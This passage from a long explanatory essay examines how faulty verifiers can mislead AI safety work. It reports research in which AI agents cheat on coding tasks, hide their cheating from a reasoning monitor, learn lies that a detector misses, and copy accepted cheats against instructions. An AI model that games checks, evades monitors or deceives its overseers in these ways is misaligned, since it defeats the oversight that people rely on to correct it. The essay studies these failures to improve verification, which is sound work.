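Individually sound studies can also lead to a wrong overall conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next system is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all fail at once.

Suppose each of ten findings has a 95% chance of being correct, and any correct one would be enough to show that the system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the findings are either all correct or all wrong, that chance is 5%, the same as for a single finding.

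This matters even if the errors are only partly shared. Suppose a common assumption has a 1% chance of being false, which would ruin every finding, and the remaining errors are independent. The chance that all ten findings are wrong is then about 1%. A reviewer who missed the common assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100 billion.

The effect reverses if the safety argument needs all ten findings, as when each one rules out a different danger.

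| How the errors are related | Any one finding is enough: chance that the argument fails | All ten are needed: chance that the argument holds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 1 in 10 trillion | 60% |
| 1% chance of a shared failure, otherwise independent | 1% | 66% |
| Fully shared | 5% | 95% |

Shared errors are therefore dangerous mainly when people treat findings as backups for one another, as they are tempted to do when there is a lot of AI-written research. The relationships between findings can also change suddenly. For example, if a new system learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once. Asking an AI to pick the few most important papers would leave fewer findings to weigh together, but people would then have to trust its choice.

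### Remedies and replies

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways of training AI to do fuzzy tasks well. One is to train it on similar tasks that are easier to mark, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and rely on the skill carrying over to designing new tests. But developers can't measure whether the skill has carried over unless they have some way to judge the new tests.

The alternative is *scalable oversight*, in which people use AI to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Debate between AI systems, for example, can narrow a disagreement to one point that a person can decide. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, helped invent this method. The paper concedes that existing versions have no good way to recombine the answers when their uncertainties are linked, as in the ten findings.

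Its more practical suggestions include testing the process on cases with known answers. Researchers could give non-experts an AI assistant and a question that experts can already settle, then see whether the non-experts reach the right answer. They could also have one AI hide errors in a collection of papers and have a separate team try to find them. Finally, an AI could condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to examine.

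Supporters of automation have a good reply, which is to start with work that people can check. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. If AI did a huge amount of this research, the results could help people safely automate the more conceptual research. Some of it might also improve the oversight methods that Bowkis and colleagues find lacking.

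Chen and colleagues answer the AISI paper directly, writing that their experiment uses an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, to judge whether a fix works. This protects against an AI that is merely good at sounding right, but a person still has to decide that the benchmark measures the right thing, which is a fuzzy task. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

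A check that the training had not damaged the small models' other abilities had a similar gap. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, in five cases by about 10 to 12 percentage points. All ten passed because the check was too imprecise to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that an agent has nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

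A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that people can measure progress in AI's abilities by something as simple as revenue, but have to rely on opinion to judge alignment. If so, automation will speed up the dangerous work more than the protective work, even if it helps with both.

Irving has since reached a more drastic conclusion than the paper he co-wrote did. By October 2026 he had moved from chief scientist at AISI to the same post at an organisation called Resolution. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and calls for a pause in AI development now. He says the figure is imprecise and reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He does not expect researchers to settle them before it is too late to change course.

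This is a serious problem for the plan, because every round needs a reliable verdict. A pause would give people more time to find out whether they can produce one. Those who favour automation could reply that a pause without AI's help might leave the same disputes open for decades. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a position between the two. It accepts that a developer may see the plan as its least bad option, but argues that companies should call the plan "frighteningly risky" and push for global rules that would make it unnecessary.

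### Before the first handover

AI can't provide the first check in this plan because nobody yet has grounds to trust it. Bowkis and colleagues say that the first AI researcher must not be scheming. People need evidence of this from behavioural tests, monitors and interpretability methods that they have already tried on models with known flaws, as OpenAI intended to do. Bowkis and colleagues also note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models write down what they intend. That advantage was already shrinking by late 2026 with models such as Claude Mythos 5.2.

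People also need to know how often the AI researcher is wrong on fuzzy tasks, including how often several copies make the same mistake. Otherwise, even an AI with no hidden goal could approve a dangerous successor by accident. People also need tests for the faults the AI researcher is supposed to correct. Tests exist for common faults like flattery, but not for faults that no model has shown yet.

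The plan therefore needs a verifier first, though a more modest one than the verifier-first view requires. It has to work on a system of roughly human ability, which people can confine and restrict to narrow tasks, rather than on a superintelligence. If people only use the system to write formal proofs, a proof checker may be enough. If they use it to decide whether its successor is safe, they need a way to validate its judgement, and the AISI paper treats that as unsolved. As in Omohundro's chain of systems, a mistake at the start could affect every later round.

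The handover may not happen on a clear date. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people still set the goals and write the safety assessments, while AI runs the experiments. But running an experiment includes deciding which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a strange result. Sonnet 5 made such choices when it selected training data for a stronger model. A developer that wants its checks ready before the handover would have to decide in advance which of these choices an AI may make without those checks.

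## Why a faulty verifier can be worse than none

Whichever order developers choose, their verifiers will sometimes be wrong. A faulty verifier can be worse than none, even though anyone who doubts it can give it less weight. This seems to conflict with a theorem the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, which says that if evidence is free, a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at it before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the theorem in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

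The proof is short. Suppose someone has to choose one of several actions and can first see the result of a test. Let P(*e*) be the probability of result *e*. Let EU(*a* | *e*) be the expected utility of action *a* given that result, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let *b* be the action the person would choose without the test. Then:

value without the test = sum over all results of P(*e*) × EU(*b* | *e*)
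value with the test = sum over all results of P(*e*) × the highest EU(*a* | *e*) of any action

Action *b* is always one of the options, so for every result the highest value is at least EU(*b* | *e*). The value with the test therefore can't be lower than the value without it, and it is higher if some possible result would change the person's choice.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz nevertheless calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. For safety verifiers, the most important condition is that the user's trust matches the test's real reliability. Someone who overrates a test still expects to gain from it, but may lose on average. Testing also must not change the thing tested or anything else the outcome depends on. The proof also assumes the test costs nothing and the person has the same options with or without it.

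### One hundred systems

Suppose developers submit 100 AI systems for release and 10 are unsafe. Each safe release is worth +1, each unsafe release −50, and each refusal 0. The verifier passes all 90 safe systems and catches 60% of the unsafe ones, so 94 systems pass, including 4 unsafe ones.

| Policy | Safe systems released | Unsafe systems released | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
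| Release everything | 90 | 10 | −410 |
| Release whatever passes | 90 | 4 | −110 |
| Release whatever passes, as imagined by a user who believes the verifier catches 99% | 90 | 0.1 | +85 |

A user who knows the true figure is no worse off with the verifier. With these values, releasing a system makes sense only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. A pass cuts that chance from 10% to 4.3%, which is still too high. The informed user would therefore refuse every system and end up with 0, the same as without the verifier, which is consistent with Good's theorem.

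The user who believes that the verifier catches 99% of unsafe systems expects +85 and gets −110. A smaller overestimate can lead to the same loss. The break-even catch rate for releasing every system that passes is 82%, so anyone who believes the rate is higher will release the same 94 systems and lose 110.

Whether this verifier is worse than none depends on what would happen without it. If a regulator would otherwise refuse everything, the verifier makes the outcome worse by 110. If developers would otherwise release everything, it makes the outcome better by 300, even though its users are badly overconfident. When nobody knows which would happen, having no verifier is worth −410*q* on average, where *q* is the chance that everything would be released. The verifier then does net harm only when *q* is below about 27%.

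A faulty verifier is a problem for people who want refusal to be the default, as Wasil and colleagues do for high-risk AI. Their rule would prevent a great deal of harm while no verifier exists. But once a faulty verifier was accepted, it could only make safety worse, because the rule would otherwise have kept out every unsafe system it passed. Where release is the default, even a poor verifier can help by blocking some unsafe systems.

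The result also depends on how bad an unsafe release is. If each one caused a loss of 20 instead of 50, releasing whatever passes would be worth +10, and the same verifier would be good enough to use. A verifier that is useful for today's systems could therefore become harmful as systems grow more dangerous, even if its error rate stays the same.

### When failed systems come back

Now suppose that developers resubmit every system that fails, and that each try gives an unsafe system an independent 40% chance of passing. After two tries, an average of 6.4 of the 10 unsafe systems have passed. After three tries, the average is 10 × (1 − 0.6³), or about 7.8, and the total value has fallen to −302. After ten tries, almost all of the unsafe systems have passed, and the total value is −407.

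Even a verifier that actually catches 99% of unsafe systems loses value as each system gets more tries. Its total value is +85 with one try per system and about +42 with ten, and it drops below zero at the twentieth.

Independent tries are an extreme assumption. A proof checker gives the same verdict on the same proof every time, so resubmitting an unchanged proof achieves nothing. The assumption is more realistic when testers draw new questions for each attempt, or when the developer makes changes that affect the verdict but not the danger. Some AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment similarly reran a training method to try to get a higher score by chance.

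Resubmission also has a legitimate purpose, since a developer may have fixed the fault. In this example, though, the fix has to be very reliable. If a rejected system has a probability *f* of being truly repaired before its next try, that try is worth

*f* × 1 + (1 − *f*) × 0.4 × (−50) = 21*f* − 20

and this is positive only if *f* is above about 95%. A user who knows how many tries a system has had can allow for them, but a developer may report only the last one.

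### Four routes to harm

A faulty verifier can do harm when people trust it more than they should, when its approval permits something that would otherwise be forbidden, when it replaces a better check, or when it selects for whatever it misses. Each of these breaks an assumption in Good's proof, and several can occur at once with the same verifier.

Misplaced trust includes trusting a verifier about things it never examined. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements, and they trace the failures to the requirements themselves. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, for example, nobody had properly dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor, so even perfect checking against the requirements would have passed the aircraft.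 Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance work, and both make it easy to assume that a system is safe in ways the verifier never checked.

Permission to release a system can do harm even when nobody is misled about the verifier's accuracy. Good's theorem is about one person who weighs all the consequences and picks the best action. Under a licensing rule, however, a pass gives the developer a right to release. If the developer earns money from each release and other people bear most of the losses, the developer will use that right even while knowing that the verifier catches only 60% of unsafe systems. The regulator may know this too but find it hard to refuse a system that has passed the published test.

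The harm from replacing an existing check with a faulty verifier depends on how good that check was. Suppose a slow human review catches 90% of unsafe systems and passes all the safe ones, and releasing the systems it passes is worth +40. If managers replace the review with the cheaper verifier, the value falls to −110. If they use both, and the two make independent errors, 0.4 unsafe systems get through on average and the value rises to +70. So the verifier is worth +30 as an addition to the review and −150 as a replacement for it. The gain from adding it shrinks if both checks tend to miss the same unsafe systems.

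Selection can let unsafe systems through even without luck or repeated tests of an unchanged system. Suppose the verifier always catches obvious flaws and never catches hidden ones, and that 6 of the 10 unsafe systems have obvious flaws. It catches 60%, as before. But if developers keep altering the rejected systems until they pass, and the alterations hide the flaws instead of removing them, all 10 unsafe systems eventually pass. The measured rate of 60% was accurate only for the original systems. Training an AI model against a verifier can produce the same effect automatically, through a huge number of small alterations.

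### A verifier inside the Linux kernel

Code that runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can control the whole machine. A feature called eBPF lets people load small programs into a running kernel, for example to measure network traffic or block an attack. Before a program runs, a verifier checks its code and rejects it if it might do something forbidden, such as altering the rest of the kernel's memory.

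*BPF and security* (Edge, 2023) reports a talk by Alexei Starovoitov, who created eBPF. Most systems for running untrusted code use a sandbox, whose constant checks slow the code down. The eBPF verifier does most of its checking in advance, so the kernel can run an approved program with "practically no run-time checks". This makes eBPF fast, but it leaves little to stop a program that the verifier wrongly approved.

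At first, users without administrator rights could load two of the 32 types of eBPF program, both of which could only read network packets and discard them. In December 2017 Jann Horn, of Google's security team Project Zero, reported eight bugs in the verifier. According to LWN's *Privilege escalation via eBPF in Linux 4.9 and beyond*, some of the bugs let a program read and write any part of the kernel's memory, and a public attack combined several of them to take full control of a machine. Until fixes arrived, the suggested remedy was to stop users without administrator rights from loading eBPF programs.

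The harm came from letting untrusted users run code inside the kernel because the verifier had passed it. Nobody would let them run unexamined code there, so without the verifier they would have had no eBPF programs to misuse. In the example of the 100 systems, this corresponds to starting at 0 and dropping further below it with each false pass.

The comparison is different for administrators, because they can already load kernel modules, which are ordinary code that no verifier examines. A mistake in a module can crash the machine. Starovoitov therefore argues that people should write all kernel modules as eBPF programs. For administrators he has a good case even if the verifier has bugs, because they start closer to −410 and an imperfect check is an improvement. They have also gained speed and flexibility. Facebook once used an eBPF program to absorb 500 gigabits per second of hostile traffic,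 about ten times as well as it could with earlier methods.

The developers eventually shut ordinary users out mainly because of attacks that exploit guessing by the processor, rather than because of verifier bugs. Modern processors guess what a program will do next and start on it early. A wrong guess leaves traces that an attacker can use to read secret data. The verifier's model of the processor left out this guessing, so an eBPF program could obey every rule about memory and still leak data. Horn had demonstrated such an attack in 2017 using eBPF code. From 2019 the developers extended the verifier to simulate wrong guesses, but researchers kept finding new variants of the attack.

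The developers eventually added a setting, on by default, that stops ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. Starovoitov said that only a handful of people needed this access, so blocking it did little harm. When a contributor to the oss-sec mailing list asked in 2025 whether any Linux distribution still allowed it by default, nobody reported one.

People still disagree about how much the kernel should rely on the verifier. Starovoitov complained that people record every verifier bug as a security flaw, even though anyone allowed to load kernel code should be expected to be able to crash the kernel. One reader of Edge's article replied, "Either the eBPF verifier is a security boundary or it isn't." Both have a point, because a bug that is only a nuisance when an administrator's program triggers it becomes a security hole when it lets in an attacker who had no other way in. But users can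 judge their risk only if the developers say clearly whether the verifier is meant to be a security boundary.

### Approving reactors by calculation

Starting in the 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) relied partly on computer programs to license large nuclear reactors, though nobody had checked the programs against a realistic experiment. A reactor's core stays hot after the chain reaction stops because its fuel is radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core again within about a minute, or the fuel may melt. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a book chapter from the early 1970s, says that engineers had designed these systems almost entirely from greatly simplified computer calculations. The programs were the verifier, and they checked the cooling system against a specification that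 included a temperature limit for the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel.

Walker and Wellock's 2010 official history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the AEC in 1975, describes how much came to depend on these systems. The AEC had protected the public partly by keeping reactors far from cities. In the 1960s utilities wanted sites closer to their customers, and the AEC became more willing to approve suburban sites, which meant relying more on safety equipment. In 1967 an expert group concluded that the containment building around a large reactor might not hold if the core melted. Emergency cooling then became the main protection against a large release of radioactivity.

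The AEC had been planning a realistic test since the early 1960s, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), in which researchers would let the coolant escape from a small reactor in Idaho. But LOFT suffered from weak management, design changes and a lack of money, partly because the AEC diverted some of its funding to a new type of reactor. Meanwhile, utilities ordered 68 reactors between 1966 and 1968, many of them far larger than any then in operation.

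Preliminary experiments called Semiscale ran between November 1970 and March 1971, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, using an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor. Researchers let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked its path, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The apparatus differed from a real reactor in so many ways that the result was weak evidence against the cooling systems, but it was much stronger evidence against the programs, which had not predicted it.

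On 1 June 1971 Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, two AEC safety specialists, warned in a memo that the calculations could not predict performance well enough to be a clear basis for licensing. On 29 June the AEC published interim criteria that still relied on calculation. A cooling system was acceptable if the "calculated course" of an accident stayed within set limits, as a federal appeals court later recounted in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The AEC was under pressure to decide quickly because full testing would have taken years and each month of delay cost the utilities millions of dollars.

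Accounts of the criteria differ. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* describes them as remarkably convenient for the industry, because every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet them. According to the NRC's history, they would have forced some plants to run at lower power. Either way, when the AEC chose its standard of proof, it already knew which reactors a strict one would stop. This is the danger described in the argument from interested designers.

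The AEC also cancelled an experiment that might have corrected the programs, which assumed that the core would keep its shape. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had found that fuel rods swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the peak that the criteria allowed. The AEC ended the funding in June 1971, soon after these results began to appear.

Public hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Norman Lauben, who had served on the task force that drafted the criteria, testified that lowering one variable in the programs by 20% could change the result from an acceptable cooling system to one that might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said 20% was within the uncertainty of measurement. Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he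 had "a basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations", especially when nobody had checked them with full-scale experiments.

The final rule, issued in January 1974, still relied on calculation but required deliberately pessimistic methods. Campaigners had asked the AEC to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power. The AEC refused. It argued that its criteria gave "reasonable assurance" of safety and that none of the experts the campaigners cited supported such a drastic step. The appeals court upheld the refusal in May 1975.

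LOFT ran its first test with a nuclear core on 9 December 1978 and another on 12 May 1979, both simulating the complete break of a large pipe. Leach and Linebarger report in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (1979) that the cladding reached about 516°C in the first test and 641°C in the second, far below the licensing limit of about 1,204°C. Within ten seconds of the break, water had rewetted and cooled the whole core, which the programs had not predicted. After the first test, analysts adjusted a program until it reproduced the rewetting. For the second test, the adjusted program came closer to the peak temperature but failed to predict the rewetting.

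The programs were therefore wrong about large breaks, but mostly in the safe direction. Leach and Linebarger calculated that a full-sized reactor would probably rewet too, and concluded that licensing calculations were more cautious than people had thought. After another decade of research, the NRC agreed. In the Federal Register of 16 September 1988, it called the licensing methods "highly conservative" and allowed companies to use more realistic ones if they accounted for the uncertainty. The old methods had produced something like false alarms, restricting some reactors unnecessarily and making their electricity more expensive.

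This finding doesn't fully vindicate the AEC's 1971 decision, because it concerns the pessimistic methods that the AEC prescribed in 1974, after hearing its critics, and rests mostly on later research. The NRC wrote that large safety margins had served the public well in 1974 because so much was uncertain. Rosen and Colmar were right that the calculations could not yet justify confidence, even though the cooling systems later did better than they had feared.

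The programs were not cautious in every part, either. The NRC found that a permitted formula for how quickly heat passes from the fuel to the coolant overestimated the cooling under some conditions. It let companies keep the formula in programs it had already approved, because the programs' other assumptions were pessimistic enough to outweigh the error. If a company later removed enough of that pessimism, it would have to stop using the formula wherever it overestimated the cooling. In *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*, the NRC later rejected two petitions from Mark Leyse, who argued from experiments on damaged fuel that parts of the rules were still not cautious enough.

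The programs were also less accurate for small leaks, which are more likely than large breaks. In March 1979, between the two LOFT tests, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading water-level reading, the operators thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The computer programs did not cause the accident. But the AEC and the industry had spent years arguing about whether calculations of a large break were good enough, and small-leak tests were moved up LOFT's schedule only after the accident. On 31 May 1979 LOFT simulated a small leak, and its instruments also showed a higher water level than the true one.

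The NRC's 1988 rule mentions another possible harm, which the programs' caution could not prevent. Because the calculations did not describe what would happen in a real accident, they might have led engineers to choose worse cooling systems and operating procedures. An engineer who needs a licence has to design for the calculated accident, and improvements that would help only in a real one may not count towards the licence.

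## What happens when AI systems are trained against a faulty verifier

Developers can use a verifier to judge a finished model or to score a model's attempts during training. In the second case, training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This *optimisation pressure* favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the verifier is wrong. When a model earns its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

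Suppose a model attempts tasks honestly 99% of the time and cheats the other 1%, in a way that the verifier can't detect. The tasks are hard, so honest attempts pass only half the time, while cheats always pass. In a simple picture of training, each round multiplies the share of each behaviour by its pass rate and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Cheating makes up 56% of attempts after seven rounds and 91% after ten. Someone who validated the verifier on the untrained model would have correctly found only one false pass in every 100 attempts.

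### A curve that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when language models are optimized against a faulty verifier. Their verifiers were *reward models*, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and used these as the faulty verifiers.

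One way to apply pressure is *best-of-n* selection, in which a model writes *n* answers and the verifier picks the one with the highest score. One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the verifier picked "A sponge", which had a verifier score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. From 100 answers it picked one about a tornado, with a verifier score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. Single questions are noisy, and from 30,000 answers the verifier picked one with a true score of 0.55. Averages over many questions followed smooth curves:

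true reward with best-of-n = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
true reward with reinforcement learning = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *d* is the distance from the starting model, whose true reward is set to 0. We calculate *d* as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, this divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The coefficient *α* describes the early improvement, and *β* describes how strongly the verifier's errors reduce it. Both depend on the verifier and the method.

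The table shows the best-of-n curve for the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing the verifier's top-scoring answer from 22,000 is no better than choosing it from six, and with 24 million answers the result is no better than taking the first one. The verifier's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the decline. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, has a similar curve. The true reward peaks at a distance of *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) from the original model and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

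Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger verifiers led to better true scores. When a larger model was trained, its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model as a smaller one's did. But the researchers warned against extrapolating from these results, because their models were too weak to manipulate a verifier deliberately.

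Training the verifier on more data does not allow much more optimisation against it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the safe amount of divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The paper varied that number from 600 to 300,000, and in the simplest version of its formula, this 500-fold increase doubles the safe divergence and raises the achievable improvement by about 40%.

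Developers can also keep retraining the verifier on fresh judgements as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new verifier for each, adds *βd* log *k* to the true reward. Under this formula, the true reward peaks ten times as far from the initial model with ten rounds as with one. They assumed that each new verifier is as good as the last, and expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. Still, the calculation gives some support to developing checks alongside the system.

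### Random errors and exploitable ones

Many verifiers make mistakes and still improve the models that train against them. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for random errors. Let *J* be the share of good answers the verifier passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. If *J* is above zero, training in the paper's mathematical model drives bad answers towards zero, and the errors only slow it down. If *J* is below zero, bad answers take over. The researchers found the same threshold when they trained a model to write programs and added random errors to the verifier's verdicts.

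The verifier in the example of the 100 systems passed every safe system and 40% of the unsafe ones, so its *J* is 0.6. It was too inaccurate to use for deciding which systems to release, but training against it would steadily reduce unsafe behaviour if its errors were random. If it instead always missed hidden flaws, training would not penalise them, and would make a hidden flaw more common if that flaw helped the model pass tasks it would otherwise fail.

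*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than how often it makes one. In one study, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, and the model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the verdicts were accurate. In another, researchers planted a flaw that the model could learn to trigger so that the verifier passed wrong answers, and true accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The model did not exploit a planted flaw that worked only half the time.

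Tolerance for random errors has limits too. A different model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the verdicts, although *J* was still 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two language models as verifiers of medical and scientific answers. The weaker verifier agreed with a panel of stronger judges 76% to 82% of the time, and the better one agreed 92% of the time. Training against the weaker verifier improved the model, but its performance peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps. With the better verifier, the model reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended, though the panel rejected some of what that verifier had newly credited.

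A verifier's error rate is a poor guide to its value in training. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two repairs to a verifier removed the same number of errors, but models trained against the two repaired versions differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. Training scores may not reveal the harm a faulty verifier does either. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares copies of the same model trained against an exact verifier and several degraded ones. Three kinds of fault did harm and another did none, but the degraded verifiers' scores did not show the harm.

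### A monitor that read the model's reasoning

In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of AI agents that write software. A second language model checked each agent's written reasoning for plans to cheat. This caught far more cheating than examining the agents' actions alone.

The team then used the monitor in training, reducing an agent's reward when the monitor found a plan to cheat in its reasoning. With limited optimisation, the agents became more capable and behaved better. Under strong optimisation, they kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intention (recounted in Vaid, 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*).

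The scoring explains why this could happen. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for passing a task and loses 1 point for showing a plan to cheat. If it passes by cheating visibly, it scores 0, the same as if it had failed honestly. If it hides the cheating, it scores 1, the same as if it had succeeded honestly. So on tasks the agent can't solve honestly, it can score only by cheating and hiding it.

OpenAI's researchers could see that the cheating had continued because they had other ways to identify it. A developer who relied on the monitor alone would have seen fewer alarms and concluded that the training had worked. Innocent-looking reasoning had been fairly good evidence that an agent was not cheating, but the training made it much weaker evidence, so the developer would have lost a useful monitor as well as failing to stop the cheating.

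### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), from the research group FAR.AI, is the closest direct test of when a faulty verifier helps and when it harms. The researchers built a set of about 65,000 examples, each containing background facts, a question and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicted the facts. Their lie detector was a simple classifier that took a model's internal activity as input. They trained it on 5% of the examples, which they assumed would be given careful and expensive labelling.

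A careful reviewer then labelled the remaining answers that the detector flagged, and a cheap reviewer labelled the others. Cheap reviewers preferred a convincing lie to the truth. The researchers simulated both kinds of reviewer with fixed scores of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

If the detector catches a share *t* of lies at random, a lie scores on average

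2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

and this is more than the truth scores only if *t* is below one-third. With a detector that catches 70% of lies, the average lie scores −0.1, so lying looks like a bad strategy. But with one training method, over 85% of the model's answers were deceptive once the detection rate fell below about 75%. The model had evidently learned which lies the detector would miss.

That method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several answers to each question and learns from their scores. The researchers also used DPO, which learns only from answers already in the dataset and so gives the model much less chance to explore. Models trained with DPO gave deceptive answers less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The table shows three of the results.

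| Training method | Lies the detector catches | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

How far training moved the model from its starting point also mattered. Developers can limit this with a penalty that grows as the model changes. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong penalty reduced deception towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. The penalty worked partly because the starting model was already fairly honest. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a similar penalty had no more effect than stopping training early.

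Without a detector, the simulated reviewers would have preferred the lie 73% of the time, so training would have rewarded lying anyway. The weak detector did harm by making the trained model look honest. In the 57% case, nearly all the model's answers scored below the threshold for a lie, so a developer who audited the model with the same detector would have passed it. Many of the lies still scored higher than honest answers, and a stricter threshold could have caught them but would also have raised more false alarms.

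Cundy and Gleave used one dataset, simulated reviewers and models of at most 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments by their colleagues on models of up to 405 billion parameters. When the researchers kept the distance from the starting model fixed and set the detector to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest.

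The trend is encouraging, but an undetected lie in one of every seven answers is a high rate for a detector that catches 99% of lies in validation. The detector also needed examples that resembled the conversations used in training. When the examples came from a different kind of conversation, false alarms could rise to impractical levels.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

A false pass can also change behaviour without any training. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, none of which learned anything permanent. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so correct code always failed. The instructions told the agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. In most experiments, a program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. As a verifier, the tests therefore rejected every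 honest solution and accepted every successful cheat.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label explained much, but not all, of the effect. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats in the record also cheated. The reviewer was excellent by the usual measure, but the cheats it rejected stayed in the record as working examples for others to copy. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop this.

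Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings posted by honest agents slowed the spread, keeping cheating at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

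Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Seeing an accepted cheat also had less effect in some conditions. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% for those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem and 32% for the rest. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

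The experiments do not show whether later training a model on cheats that the verifier accepted would cause lasting harm. Screening the data first may not be enough to prevent it, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Keeping some verifiers out of training

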